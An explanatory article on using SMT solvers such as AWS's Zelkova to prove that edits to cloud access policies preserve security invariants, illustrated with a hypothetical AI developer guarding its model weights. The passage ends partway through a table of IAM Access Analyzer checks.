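# Proving That Changes to Access Policies Preserve Security Invariants

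## Access policies, invariants and the solvers that check them

An access policy is a written set of statements that a computer system uses to decide who may do what to which data. Cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing over the internet, use such policies to control access to nearly everything they host. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes about one billion access decisions per second.

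Customers write most of these policies themselves and edit them constantly, for a new hire, a new service or an urgent fix. One changed line can open data to people nobody had in mind. The person who changes it often can't see this from the line alone, because its effect depends on all the other statements in force. Since the late 2010s engineers have had tools that translate policies into logical formulas and prove, over every possible request, that a policy keeps to a stated rule. A company that trains AI models might want such a proof, before each edit takes effect, for a rule like "no single principal can read the model weights". (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has a copy of them can run the model.)

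### How a cloud system decides a request

A request is one attempted access, and it has four parts. The principal is the identity that makes the request, such as a user, a role or a service. The action is the operation requested, such as fetching a file. The resource is what the action applies to. The context is any other information available to the system at that moment, such as the network address, the time, or whether the user signed in with a second factor.

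A role is an identity that doesn't belong to any particular person. An authorized person or program can assume the role temporarily and work with its permissions. AWS (2025) specifies that the principal making the request is then the temporary session, not the role itself or the person's own user identity. One person can therefore act as several principals in a day.

A policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may add a condition on the context. In one example from AWS's overview of policies, a statement lets a user list and fetch the files in a bucket (a named container for stored files) of confidential data. Its condition is that the user has signed in with multi-factor authentication. If the condition is false, the statement doesn't apply.

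Three rules turn the statements into a decision. The system starts from "no". A matching allow statement changes the answer to "yes". A matching deny statement changes it back to "no", however many allow statements match. The order of the statements makes no difference, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, point out. For a single policy and a request r, this comes to:

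allowed(r) = (some allow statement matches r) and not (some deny statement matches r)

A request can therefore be refused in two ways, and the difference matters when people edit policies. The user without a second factor gets an implicit deny because no statement allowed the request. A new allow statement, perhaps in a policy that another team wrote, can undo that refusal. An explicit deny overrides any number of new allow statements, so access opens only if someone removes or narrows the deny.

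AWS makes one exception to the default "no". The root user, the original owner identity of an account, starts with full access.

### The kinds of policy

AWS supports nine types of policy. Six of them do most of the work in what follows:

- An identity-based policy sits on a user, a group or a role and lists what that identity may do.
- A resource-based policy sits on a resource and lists who may use it. Bucket policies are the common case. A role has one too, called a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role.
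- A permissions boundary sits on a user or role and caps what its identity-based policies can grant. It grants nothing itself.
- A service control policy caps what users and roles can do in the accounts of a whole organisation, root users included.
- A resource control policy is the matching cap on the resource side. It limits what anyone, inside the organisation or outside it, can do to the resources in those accounts.
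- A session policy caps a single temporary session.

The other three are endpoint policies, which restrict traffic that arrives through a particular private network connection, and access control lists and resource shares, which give other accounts access to resources.

Within one account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the permissions from identity-based and resource-based policies as a union, and the result of adding a permissions boundary to identity-based policies as an intersection. There are exceptions, some of them surprising, but an explicit deny in any applicable policy still overrides any allow. A principal's effective access is what it can do after all these rules are applied, and it isn't written down in any single document.

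### An AI developer with one bucket of weights

A hypothetical small AI developer keeps its model weights in one storage bucket and encrypts them with one key held in AWS's key management service. The developer has four roles and six employees.

| Role | What it is for | Rights on the bucket | Rights on the key | Who can assume it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainer | Runs training jobs and saves new weights | Read and write | Encrypt and decrypt | Asha, Bruno |
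| Server | Loads the weights to answer customers' queries | Read | Decrypt | Chen |
| Researcher | Studies the model's behaviour | Read | None | Bruno, Dina |
| Administrator | Manages roles and policies | Edit the bucket's policy | Edit the key's policy | Emeka, Freya |

The researcher role can read from the bucket because evaluation reports are stored there too, but it can't read the weights, which are encrypted under a different key. According to AWS's storage documentation, downloading a file encrypted this way requires permission to decrypt with the key as well as permission to read the file. The storage service sends an encrypted data key to the key service, which returns a usable data key, and the storage service then decrypts the file. A role can therefore read the weights only if two separate access decisions both allow it.

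The researchers' access depends on the key. Each key has exactly one key policy, and no principal, not even the root user or the key's creator, has any permission on a key without an explicit allow. An identity-based policy can't supply that allow unless the key policy lets it. The default key policy does, through a statement that AWS describes as giving control of the key to the account and its administrators. Suppose the invented company has replaced the default with a stricter policy that lets the trainer and server roles decrypt and gives the administrator role only the right to edit the policy.

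That right to edit is the problem. Changing a key policy is itself an action that requires a permission, PutKeyPolicy, as AWS notes in a support article. Emeka can't read the weights now, but he could add a line to the key policy that lets the administrator role decrypt, add another to the bucket policy that lets it read, and download the file the same day. The weights could also get out without malice on his part, if someone stole a laptop with his session on it or if he made an honest edit that allowed more than he meant.

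The company can't solve this by giving nobody the right to edit. If a key policy gives access to just one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody can manage the key until the customer gets AWS Support to restore access. Most companies accept the risk of letting someone edit policies and rely on logs to catch abuse afterwards, which is reasonable for data that loses its value or that a court can order someone to return. This works less well for weights because a copy is as good as the original, and withdrawing Emeka's permission at noon doesn't recover the file he took at eleven. The company should therefore check an edit before it takes effect.

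### Rules about today and rules about every future state

The state of the system is everything that affects access at one moment: all the policies, the roles, and who can assume which role. "The administrator role cannot read the weights" is true of the company's state this morning. An auditor could confirm it now, and it could still be false by the afternoon.

An invariant is a stronger claim, a property that must hold in every state of the system, before and after each change. AWS defines security invariants in much the same way, as "statements that will always hold true for your business and applications", a definition quoted in Securosis' *Defining Security Invariants*. AWS's *Permission GuardRails* describes them more practically, as things an organisation doesn't want to allow, under rules that seldom change, and recommends service control policies for enforcing them. One of Amazon's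 own invariants, described on the AWS security blog, is that in every AWS account Amazon uses, only its Information Security team may delete or modify the roles that team uses to monitor and control access. This rule protects access control itself rather than any particular data.

A cap doesn't fully enforce such a rule, though. Organisation-wide caps don't apply to the management account, from which the organisation runs its other accounts. Securosis' *Implementing Security Invariants in an AWS Management Account* recommends putting a permissions boundary on every principal there instead. A cap is also a policy, so somebody can edit it.

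How would one prove a claim about all future states, when nobody knows what they will be? The standard method is induction. Write P(s) for "the property holds in state s". First show P for the starting state. Then show that every change the system permits, from a state s to a state s′, preserves it:

if P(s), then P(s′)

If both parts hold, no sequence of permitted changes can lead to a state where P fails, however long the sequence.

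There are two ways to get the second part. One is to reason about every change that anyone has the power to make. This fails for the invented company because Emeka has the power to make a bad change. The other is to put all changes through a gate that works out the state each would produce and refuses the change unless P holds in that state. Then only the safety of the proposed edit matters, not what Emeka might want to do in general. This argument works only if no change can bypass the gate, including changes to the gate itself.

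Either way, someone has to show that P holds in a given state, and P is usually a statement about all requests. For example, "The researcher role cannot decrypt with the weights key" means that the role can't do so from any address, at any hour, with or without a second factor.

### Asking for a counterexample

Checking every possible request one by one is infeasible. A 32-bit IPv4 address can take about 4.3 billion values, and it is only one field of the context. Backes and colleagues report that people who tried to enumerate all possible requests to a policy quickly found it intractable.

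An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver gets around this. It is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the variables can be numbers, text strings, bit patterns and so on. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns them; otherwise, the formula is unsatisfiable.

To prove that a property holds for all requests, one uses the solver to search for a request that breaks it. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no such request exists and the property is proved. If the result is "satisfiable", the property fails, and the values the solver returns are a counterexample.

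AWS illustrates this on its security blog with school algebra. To check whether x + y > x − y for all numbers, the solver looks for values that make it false and finds, say, x = 5 and y = −1. If y is assumed to be positive, no such values exist, so the statement is proved. The same method works for strings. The statement "appending b to a gives a string longer than a" is false when b is empty, but it always holds if "longer than" is changed to "at least as long as".

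Now the weights key. Its policy has one statement that allows decryption, and it covers the trainer and server roles. Ask for a request that the policy allows and that comes from the researcher role:

(principal = trainer or principal = server) and action = decrypt and principal = researcher

No principal can be both the researcher and one of the other two, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The contradiction holds for every network address, so one short calculation can cover a huge number of requests without the solver trying any addresses.

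Suppose Freya then adds a statement that allows every role in the account to decrypt, provided the user signed in with a second factor. The same question is now satisfiable, and the solver returns a request such as principal = researcher, action = decrypt, second factor = yes. From this, Freya can see that her change lets any researcher who signs in with a second factor decrypt.

The solver's result applies to the researcher role, not to the people who can assume it. Bruno can also assume the trainer role, so he could read the weights even before Freya's edit, and no counterexample about researchers would show this.

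Solvers of this kind have long been used outside research. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that Amazon's applications, including access-policy analysis, call the open-source solver cvc5 about one billion times a day.

### Why samples and text searches miss cases

Two common checks need less computation but can fail by being unsound or incomplete. A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects every policy is sound and one that approves every policy is complete.

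One easy check is to try sample requests, and AWS has a simulator that tests individual requests. Backes and colleagues give an example that shows the weakness of this approach, though they use it to make a broader point about policies. A university keeps an exam and its answers in a folder. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both files. One of the policies in the example allows everybody to read everything in the folder but denies students the answers. The four obvious requests (student and assistant, exam and answers) all give the right result. Yet anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant, including any stranger on the internet, can read the answers, and none of the four requests covers this case. A sample that fails is a real breach, so sampling raises no false alarms, but it is unsound as proof that a policy is safe.

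The other quick check is to search the policy's text for suspicious patterns, typically a wildcard (an asterisk that matches anything) where the principal should be. This search is neither sound nor complete, because it can miss policies that are open to the public and flag policies that are not. AWS's blog post describes a bucket policy whose author meant to block one principal but instead wrote a statement allowing every principal except that one, which let in nearly everyone in the world, including anonymous users. Such a statement needs no wildcard, so the search can miss it. The search also flags a policy that has a wildcard principal but limits requests to the company's own private network connection, even though that policy is not open to the public.

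A solver can do better on both counts, but it checks only the formula. If the formula misstates what the policy does, a correct "unsatisfiable" can still leave the weights exposed. A solver-based check can also end without an answer. Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues built to turn policies into formulas, returns "unknown" when a policy contains a construct it can't handle or when the solver runs out of time. A gate that fails closed, treating "unknown" as a failure, remains sound but is less complete, since it will occasionally refuse a harmless edit. That is probably the right tradeoff for a file that nobody can take back once it has leaked, although Emeka and Freya will need some way to get an urgent, harmless change through when the solver times out.

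## Translating one policy into a logical formula

Zelkova translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. This is easier than translating an ordinary computer program because, as Backes and colleagues point out, AWS's policy language has no loops and no data structures that grow during evaluation. Each statement is therefore a fixed test of one request, so the policy can be translated piece by piece into a formula with the same structure.

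### From statements to a formula

Write A1, A2 and so on for the formulas of the allow statements, and D1, D2 and so on for those of the deny statements. The earlier rule for a single policy then becomes

policy = (A1 or A2 or …) and not (D1 or D2 or …)

Each statement has a formula of its own:

statement = (principal = one of the listed principals) and (action = one of the listed actions) and (resource = one of the listed resources) and (every condition holds)

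A request matches a statement when it matches at least one value in every field. A statement that names two roles and two actions therefore covers all four pairings. Someone who wants the trainer role to read and write, and the server role only to read, has to write two statements.

*CloudSec* (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, 2023) and *AccessRefinery* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both from groups outside Amazon, describe analysis tools that use the same formula. Its overall structure isn't in dispute, but it is difficult to define what "=" and "holds" mean for wildcards, network addresses and missing information.

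Here is a possible policy for the invented company's bucket, under the name `lab`. The first three statements give the four roles the rights they had in the earlier table. The fourth is new and blocks downloads of the weights from outside the company's network address range.

| Statement | Effect | Principals | Action | Resource | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Allow | trainer, server, researcher | GetObject (read) | `lab/*` | None |
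| A2 | Allow | trainer | PutObject (write) | `lab/*` | None |
| A3 | Allow | administrator | PutBucketPolicy | `lab` | None |
| D1 | Deny | `*` (anyone) | GetObject | `lab/weights/*` | Address not in 203.0.113.0/24 |

The translation is:

- A1 = (principal = trainer or principal = server or principal = researcher) and action = GetObject and "lab/" is a prefix of resource
- A2 = principal = trainer and action = PutObject and "lab/" is a prefix of resource
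- A3 = principal = administrator and action = PutBucketPolicy and resource = "lab"
- D1 = action = GetObject and "lab/weights/" is a prefix of resource and not (the request has an address and it is in 203.0.113.0/24)
- policy = (A1 or A2 or A3) and not D1

D1 doesn't mention the principal because a lone `*` matches every string, so a test for it would always be true. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimisation in Zelkova that drops such tests.

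Suppose Dina, in the researcher role, tries to open lab/reports/march.pdf from home. A1 is true. D1 is false because the file isn't under lab/weights/, so the policy allows the request. If she tries to open lab/weights/v3 from home, both A1 and D1 are true, so the policy denies the request.

A solver can treat the principal, action, resource and address as unknowns. To check whether anyone can download weights from an address outside the range, one adds those conditions to the policy formula. Any request that meets them makes D1 true and the policy false, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable". If one instead asks whether the researcher role can download a weights file, the solver finds a request that satisfies the formula, for example from 203.0.113.7. The bucket's policy therefore allows the download, and only the key's policy keeps the researchers out.

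### Wildcards

In these patterns, `*` stands for any number of characters, including none, and `?` for exactly one. Solvers that handle text have built-in tests for whether one string starts another, ends it, or occurs inside it. Zelkova uses these tests for patterns with up to two asterisks. For example, `lab/*` becomes a prefix test, `lab/*.pdf` a prefix test plus a suffix test, and `*weights*` a test for whether the string contains "weights".

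The translation needs a correction when a pattern's prefix and suffix can overlap. Backes and colleagues give the example `ab*bc`. The string "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it has only one b where the pattern requires two. Zelkova therefore also tests that the string is not "abc". Such overlaps are common in file paths, because a wildcard often has a slash on both sides. The pattern `lab/*/final` requires two slashes, but the path `lab/final` has only one, which would count as both the end of the prefix and the start of the suffix.

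The harm from a forgotten correction would depend on whether the pattern is in an allow or a deny statement. In an allow statement, the formula would permit a request that the real system refuses, and a check that nobody has access might raise a false alarm. In a deny statement, the formula would refuse a request that the real system permits, and the check could miss a real opening. So the encoding has to be exact, and erring on the generous or the strict side isn't enough.

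With three or more asterisks, the simple tests also fail because they don't check the order of the pieces. For `a*b*c*d`, they would require a string that starts with a, contains b, contains c and ends with d. The string "acbd" passes all four tests but doesn't match the pattern. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a `?`, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns that keeps the order.

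Zelkova also falls back on regular expressions for some text conditions that ignore case. AWS has both case-sensitive and case-insensitive text conditions. If every condition on a piece of information ignores case, Zelkova can convert the comparison values to lower case. If a policy mixes the two kinds, lowercasing would break the case-sensitive comparison, so Zelkova writes the case-insensitive one as a regular expression. For example, "Uploads" becomes a pattern that accepts u or U, then p or P, and so on to the end of the word.

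### Network addresses and numbers

An IPv4 address is a string of 32 bits, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. In the range 203.0.113.0/24, the "/24" means that the first 24 bits are fixed and the last eight can be anything. To test whether an address is in the range, Zelkova sets the last eight bits to zero and compares the result with 203.0.113.0. In hexadecimal notation this is

(address & FFFFFF00) = CB007100

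where "&" keeps a bit only if it is 1 on both sides. This one comparison covers 256 addresses. If Freya changed the range to /16, the mask would be FFFF0000, the comparison value CB000000, and the range 65,536 addresses. Every address that passes the /24 test also passes the /16 test, and a solver can prove this from the bits without listing any addresses.

The policy language can compare a number with a fixed value, but it can't add two numbers or take the length of a string. These limits keep the formulas within a part of logic that solvers handle well.

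### Conditions on information that may be missing

Most conditions test a condition key, which is a named piece of the request's context such as the source address or the private network that the request came through. Not every request carries every key. To handle this, Zelkova gives each key two variables, one for its value and one true-or-false variable for whether the key exists. An ordinary condition becomes

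condition = key exists and (value matches v1 or value matches v2 or …)

If the key is missing, the condition is false. Other kinds of condition behave differently, and policy authors can easily get this wrong. The rules in the table come from AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* and Backes and colleagues.

| Kind of condition | Formula | Result when the key is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (`StringEquals`, `IpAddress`) | key exists and value matches | False |
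| Negated (`StringNotLike`, `NotIpAddress`) | not (key exists and value matches) | True |
| Ending in `IfExists` | if key exists, then value matches | True |
| Beginning with `ForAllValues` | every value present matches | True |

The last two rows follow from the logical meaning of "if" and "every". The statement "If the key exists, its value is X" is true when the key is missing. `ForAllValues` is for keys that can hold several values at once, and a statement about every value is true when there are no values.

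D1 in the weights bucket has a negated condition, which is true when a request carries no source address. If the server role's requests arrive over a private connection without a source address, the deny applies and the server role can't load the model. The company's product then goes down, which is a nuisance but doesn't compromise security.

Freya might replace D1 with an `IpAddressIfExists` condition on A1. The server role would work again, but any request without an address would also pass the condition, including one from the researcher role over a private connection unrelated to the company. She might add a second `IfExists` condition for the company's own private network, but AWS's documentation of this pair of conditions notes that the result is still true if both keys are missing. A solver would find the problem at once because "address exists = no" is one of the values it checks.

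`ForAllValues` can cause more serious errors. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that let anyone send a message, provided it comes from one particular source. The only difference is that the second policy has `ForAllValues` in front of its condition. A request with no source key fails the ordinary condition but passes the `ForAllValues` one, so the second queue accepts messages from anyone. Zelkova classifies both policies correctly. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* recommends adding a `Null` condition, which tests whether the key is present.

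Deny statements can fail in the opposite direction. One of AWS's examples denies a copying operation when the key for an encrypted connection has the value "false". If the key is missing, the deny doesn't match, and the request goes through if some allow statement covers it.

The general formula for conditions in Backes and colleagues' paper requires the key to exist, whatever the operator. Taken literally, this is wrong for negated conditions. It would make D1 false for a request with no address, which would only cause a false alarm, but with a negated condition on an allow statement, the tool would miss access that the policy allows. The paper uses a simplified version of the language, so this is more likely a simplification in the explanation than a bug in Zelkova, but anyone rebuilding the tool from the paper needs to correct it.

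The formula should also specify when each key can be present or missing. According to AWS, the key for the time at which temporary credentials were issued is present only in requests that use such credentials, and the key for the maximum number of results is always present when someone lists a bucket. Without these facts, the solver's counterexample may be a request that no real client could send.

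### Hard in the worst case, usually fast

Backes and colleagues state that wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all cases of any of them quickly.

Searching for a string that matches some of a policy's patterns and avoids others can take a long time. One way to search is to build the string a character at a time and record how far the match has got in each pattern. With ten patterns and about twenty possible positions in each, there are 20 to the power of 10 combinations of positions, or roughly ten trillion. The search needs little memory, because it can store the current combination as ten small numbers, but it may have to go through a huge number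 of combinations before it finds a string or establishes that none exists.

Negation seems to make the problem this hard. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues, 2021) studies how hard it is to decide whether some string satisfies every constraint in a list. If each constraint is a pattern with asterisks, or a choice among several such patterns, the problem is NP-complete. That is still hard, but whenever a suitable string exists, there is one short enough to write down and check quickly. If the constraints can also require that the string not match a pattern, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and a short string may no longer exist. Deny statements add this kind of negation to a policy. The parallel isn't exact, because the constraints in the paper's theorems are finite automata (simple machines that read a string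 and accept or reject it), while a policy contains the patterns themselves.

Good solvers can fail on even small problems. Backes and colleagues ask whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does, plus another b. The general-purpose solvers Z3, from Microsoft, and CVC4 both failed to answer. They are designed for a broader class of text problems, in which strings can be joined and equated, and small changes to a formula could turn a fast query into one that never finished. The Zelkova team therefore built Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that converts regular expressions into automata and works on the automata instead. In principle, this method always reaches an answer, although the automata can become very large.

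Zelkova runs the solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. The 2018 paper counts which solver was fastest on two million randomly selected checks:

| Result of the check | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsatisfiable (one million) | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable (one million) | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

The zero helps explain why real queries are much easier than the theory suggests. In the experience of Backes and colleagues, an "unsatisfiable" result always came from the simple parts of the formula, such as a principal that would have to be two different roles at once, so the solver can stop without looking at the difficult patterns. When a formula is satisfiable, the solver has to find values that meet every constraint, including the difficult ones. Z3Automata sometimes won on these formulas, often because the other two never finished. At ten million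 satisfiable checks a day, even a win rate of 525 in a million would come to about 5,000 wins.

On one million randomly chosen policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula, but up to 10,000 questions took longer. The questions concerned policies that AWS's customers and services submitted in 2018, and times can differ for other collections. Kang and colleagues, who tested real and synthetic policies, report between 28 and 4,545 milliseconds per solver query. Even the slow end of that range would be tolerable for a company that edits the policy on its weights a few times a week, but the gate has to fail closed if a query never finishes.

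Work outside Amazon supports running several solvers. Stubbs and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to prove that a policy allowing `/sys1*` grants no more than one allowing `/*`. Z3 hung, but cvc5, the successor of CVC4, proved it. On another pair of policies, with two or three statements each, cvc5 hung and Z3 found the proof. The team needed both solvers to analyse more than 3,000 real permissions on a research computing platform, because each missed some proofs that the other found.

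The volume of calls has grown a great deal since 2018, when AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, Whalen puts Amazon's total use of SAT and SMT solvers at more than a billion calls a day, and the Amazon Science site gives about the same number for cvc5 alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with the early ones, because they include work on code and other products as well as policies, and because one question to Zelkova starts several solvers. Barnett and colleagues list the solvers in use in 2025 as Z3, CVC4, cvc5 and NFA2SAT. CVC4 is still used alongside its successor, cvc5, but Z3Automata is no longer on the list. Their newer tool, which builds on Zelkova to analyse several policies together, answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds, with a median of 182.

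### Whether the problem needs a proof at all

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) described using an SMT solver to build a simplified version of Zelkova based on the 2018 paper. Kaushik concluded that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space".

The policy on the weights bucket distinguishes only five kinds of principal (the four roles and everyone else), four kinds of action (the three it names and all others) and four kinds of resource (the bucket itself, files under lab/weights/, other files in the bucket, and everything else). The address can be inside the range, outside it or missing. This makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 cases, and a short script could check all of them without a solver.

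But such a script would give a proof, provided the 240 cases cover every possible request and all requests within a case get the same answer. Checking every case is then as conclusive as an "unsatisfiable" result from Z3. The example suggests that small policies don't need an SMT solver, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Kang and colleagues use much the same idea to speed up their tool. They sort the possible values of each field into groups that the policy can't tell apart, then number the groups so that a simpler solver can work with the numbers. When they used this method to summarise who can do what under a policy, the tool ran about 10 times faster on real policies and 10 to 100 times faster on synthetic ones. The method is limited because overlapping patterns multiply the groups. Twenty patterns that overlap in every possible way would split the strings into more than a million groups.

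Searching the policy's text for known mistakes takes less work, but it gives up the guarantee. Backes and colleagues argue that such checks are unsound. For example, a search for public access without a condition would pass both message queue policies. One could add rules about `ForAllValues`, `IfExists`, and negated conditions on allow statements, but each rule catches only a mistake that somebody has already noticed, so the list can't show that no others remain.

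This shows that pattern checks can miss dangerous policies, but not how often. Backes and colleagues give examples but no miss rate, and they work for the company that sells the product. If a well-kept list of patterns caught all but one in a hundred thousand dangerous policies, most companies could reasonably rely on it alone. Stedi, a software company that stores its customers' data on AWS, wanted a guarantee that a list of known mistakes can't give, so it built its own checker on top of Z3. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) explain in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* that its employees must be able to prove that no Stedi identity can ever reach customer data.

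Model weights look closer to Stedi's case than to the ordinary one. There are few policies to check, they can be kept simple, and the harm from a single missed error can't be undone. Kaushik's objection is probably right for the thousands of buckets where someone can notice a leak and close it, but it seems wrong for model weights. Kaushik still encouraged the audience to adopt tools like Zelkova, and saw a bigger weakness in the rules that people must write for the tool to check. Zelkova takes each rule as a second policy to compare with the first, and Kaushik argued that this makes broad rules difficult to write.

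## Proving whether a new version of a policy opens access

A broad rule can be hard to write as a second policy, but for an ordinary edit, the version in force can serve as the second policy. Comparing the two versions shows whether the edit allows any request that the old version refused, without anyone having to state a rule first.

### Four outcomes of a comparison

Policy A is at most as permissive as policy B if B allows every request that A allows. Backes and colleagues describe this comparison as the fundamental mechanism of Zelkova. Written out, it means that for every request r,

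if A(r), then B(r)

A counterexample would be a request that A allows and B refuses. For an edit, A is the new version and B the old one, so the formula to check is

new and not old

This formula is true for exactly the requests that the edit newly allows, so the edit opens access if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

Swapping the versions gives "old and not new", which is true for the requests that the edit takes away. The two results together put every edit into one of four groups:

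| "new and not old" | "old and not new" | The new version is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Equivalent |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Less permissive |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | More permissive |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Incomparable |

Zelkova returns one of these four, or "unknown".

People who test a policy by hand tend to check only whether it allows the access it should. The faulty policy on the university's exam folder passes this check, so the intended policy is at most as permissive as the faulty one. The reverse is not true, because the faulty policy also lets in strangers and lets students read any other file in the folder, such as the class roster.

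The size of a change to a policy's text is a poor guide to its effect on access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) compares 546 pairs of AWS policies, each made up of a policy from a user forum and a mutant, which is a mechanically altered copy. The mutant was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126, almost a quarter of the total. The solver timed out on the other 26. Engineers edit policies for a purpose, unlike the mutation process, so these shares don't predict how often a real edit opens access.

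### A long rewrite and a one-word edit

Suppose Freya reorganises the four-statement policy on the `lab` bucket by role, to make it easier for an auditor to read:

| Statement | Effect | Principals | Action | Resource | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1 | Allow | trainer | GetObject, PutObject | `lab/*` | None |
| N2 | Allow | server | GetObject | `lab/*` | None |
| N3 | Allow | server | GetObject | `lab/weights/*` | None |
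| N4 | Allow | researcher | GetObject | `lab/*` | None |
| N5 | Allow | administrator | PutBucketPolicy | `lab` | None |
| N6 | Deny | `*` (anyone) | GetObject | `lab/weights/*` | Address in neither 203.0.113.0/25 nor 203.0.113.128/25 |

Only the administrator's statement is unchanged, yet both formulas are unsatisfiable, so the two versions are equivalent. N1, N2 and N4 let the same three roles download files as the old A1 did, and N3 adds nothing to N2. The two ranges in N6 are the lower and upper halves of the old range, so an address outside both is outside the old range. A request with no address matches the deny in both versions. Because the versions are equivalent, a reviewer doesn't need to check the rewrite line by line for added access to the bucket.

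Now suppose the company keeps its original four statements but replaces the deny, D1, with a condition on A1. The condition uses `StringEquals` to require that downloads come through the company's private network, which has the identifier vpc-lab. Dina complains that she can no longer open her reports from home. AWS suggests the `IfExists` operators for keys that only some requests include, so Freya changes `StringEquals` to `StringEqualsIfExists`, and Dina can open her reports again.

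| The request's network key | Old condition | New condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present, with the value vpc-lab | True | True |
| Present, with another value | False | False |
| Missing | False | True |

The versions differ only in the last row. The statements about uploading and editing the policy concern other actions, so they drop out, and "new and not old" reduces to

(principal = trainer or principal = server or principal = researcher) and action = GetObject and "lab/" is a prefix of resource and not (network key exists)

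One request that satisfies this has principal = server, action = GetObject, resource = lab/weights/v3 and no network key. A request carries the key only if it arrives through a private network's endpoint, so requests over the internet don't have it. Freya's condition was meant to block those requests, but after the edit it blocks only requests from other private networks. Since the server role can also decrypt the weights, someone who stole its credentials could download them from anywhere on the internet. The reverse formula, "old and not new", is unsatisfiable, so the new version is strictly more permissive.

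### Earlier tools for comparing policies

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) uses the motivating example of a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator hurriedly changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the change affected. The paper's tool, Margrave, performs change-impact analysis, which lists the differences between two versions of a policy. This suits organisations that have never written down their security rules precisely.

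Margrave reads policies in XACML, a standard policy language. It makes a true-or-false variable for each value that a policy names, such as role = student, and turns the policy into a decision diagram. Each request follows a path from the top of the diagram, branching on the variables, to one of four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" when no rule covers the request, and "excluded" when the request contradicts an assumption about the organisation, such as that no professor is also a student. Margrave compares two versions by merging their diagrams into one with sixteen possible results, one for each pair of old and new results. A user can then extract every request that went from deny to permit.

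The paper tests this on a university's grading policy. A policy author adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight newly permitted cases, four of which involve external grades, the final grades that only faculty should assign. An alert administrator would notice a problem, because adding assistants shouldn't affect those grades. After a correction, the newly permitted cases involve only assistants and internal grades. The comparison took two milliseconds on the policy of a real conference-management system with 50 variables.

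Margrave depended on someone noticing the bad lines in the list. It also couldn't handle complex conditions, and Fisler and colleagues expected that representing the data itself would make the diagrams grow enormously. A later version let users write the comparison as a query. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the query returns one case in which two conference policies disagree. A reviewer who is also an author asks to read a paper that is assigned to them despite a conflict of interest.

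Hughes and Bultan (2008), in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, replaced the diagrams with a formula that is satisfiable exactly when one policy fails to stay within another. They passed it to a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. One example combines two election policies so that a permit from either is enough. The first lets people vote if they are at least 18 and haven't voted yet, and the second lets people ask for the current results. The counterexample is a 17-year-old who has already voted and sends one request with two actions, "vote" and "getresult". The second policy permits the request, so this person can vote any number of times.

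Hughes and Bultan had to limit each field to a fixed number of values to encode such problems as true-or-false variables. They point out that if action names had to be shorter than six characters, the solver could try "vote" but not "getresult", and would miss this bug. Their check is sound only when the limit is at least as large as the real set of values, and no limit is large enough for strings of unlimited length. They also represented comparisons like "age is less than 18" as plain true-or-false variables, which could cause false alarms, although none came up in their tests.

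Zelkova avoids the limit because its SMT solvers work with strings of any length. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) also uses an SMT solver to compare policies, written in its own language. It deals explicitly with missing attributes, the case that Freya's one-word edit depends on.

One drawback of the move to solvers is that a solver returns only one changed case, whereas Margrave lists them all. Freya's counterexample shows the server role, but her edit also lets in the trainer and researcher roles. If she fixed only the case she saw, she would have to run the check again to find the others.

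### What the three AWS checks cover

AWS sells these comparisons as "custom policy checks" in IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for finding and trimming excess permissions. There are three of them:

| Check | Input | PASS means | Leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheckNoNewAccess | Two policies and their type | The new policy allows nothing that the existing one refuses | Whether the existing policy was already too wide |
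| CheckAccessNotGranted | One policy, its type, and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy grants none of the listed access | Differences in who makes the request and under what conditions |
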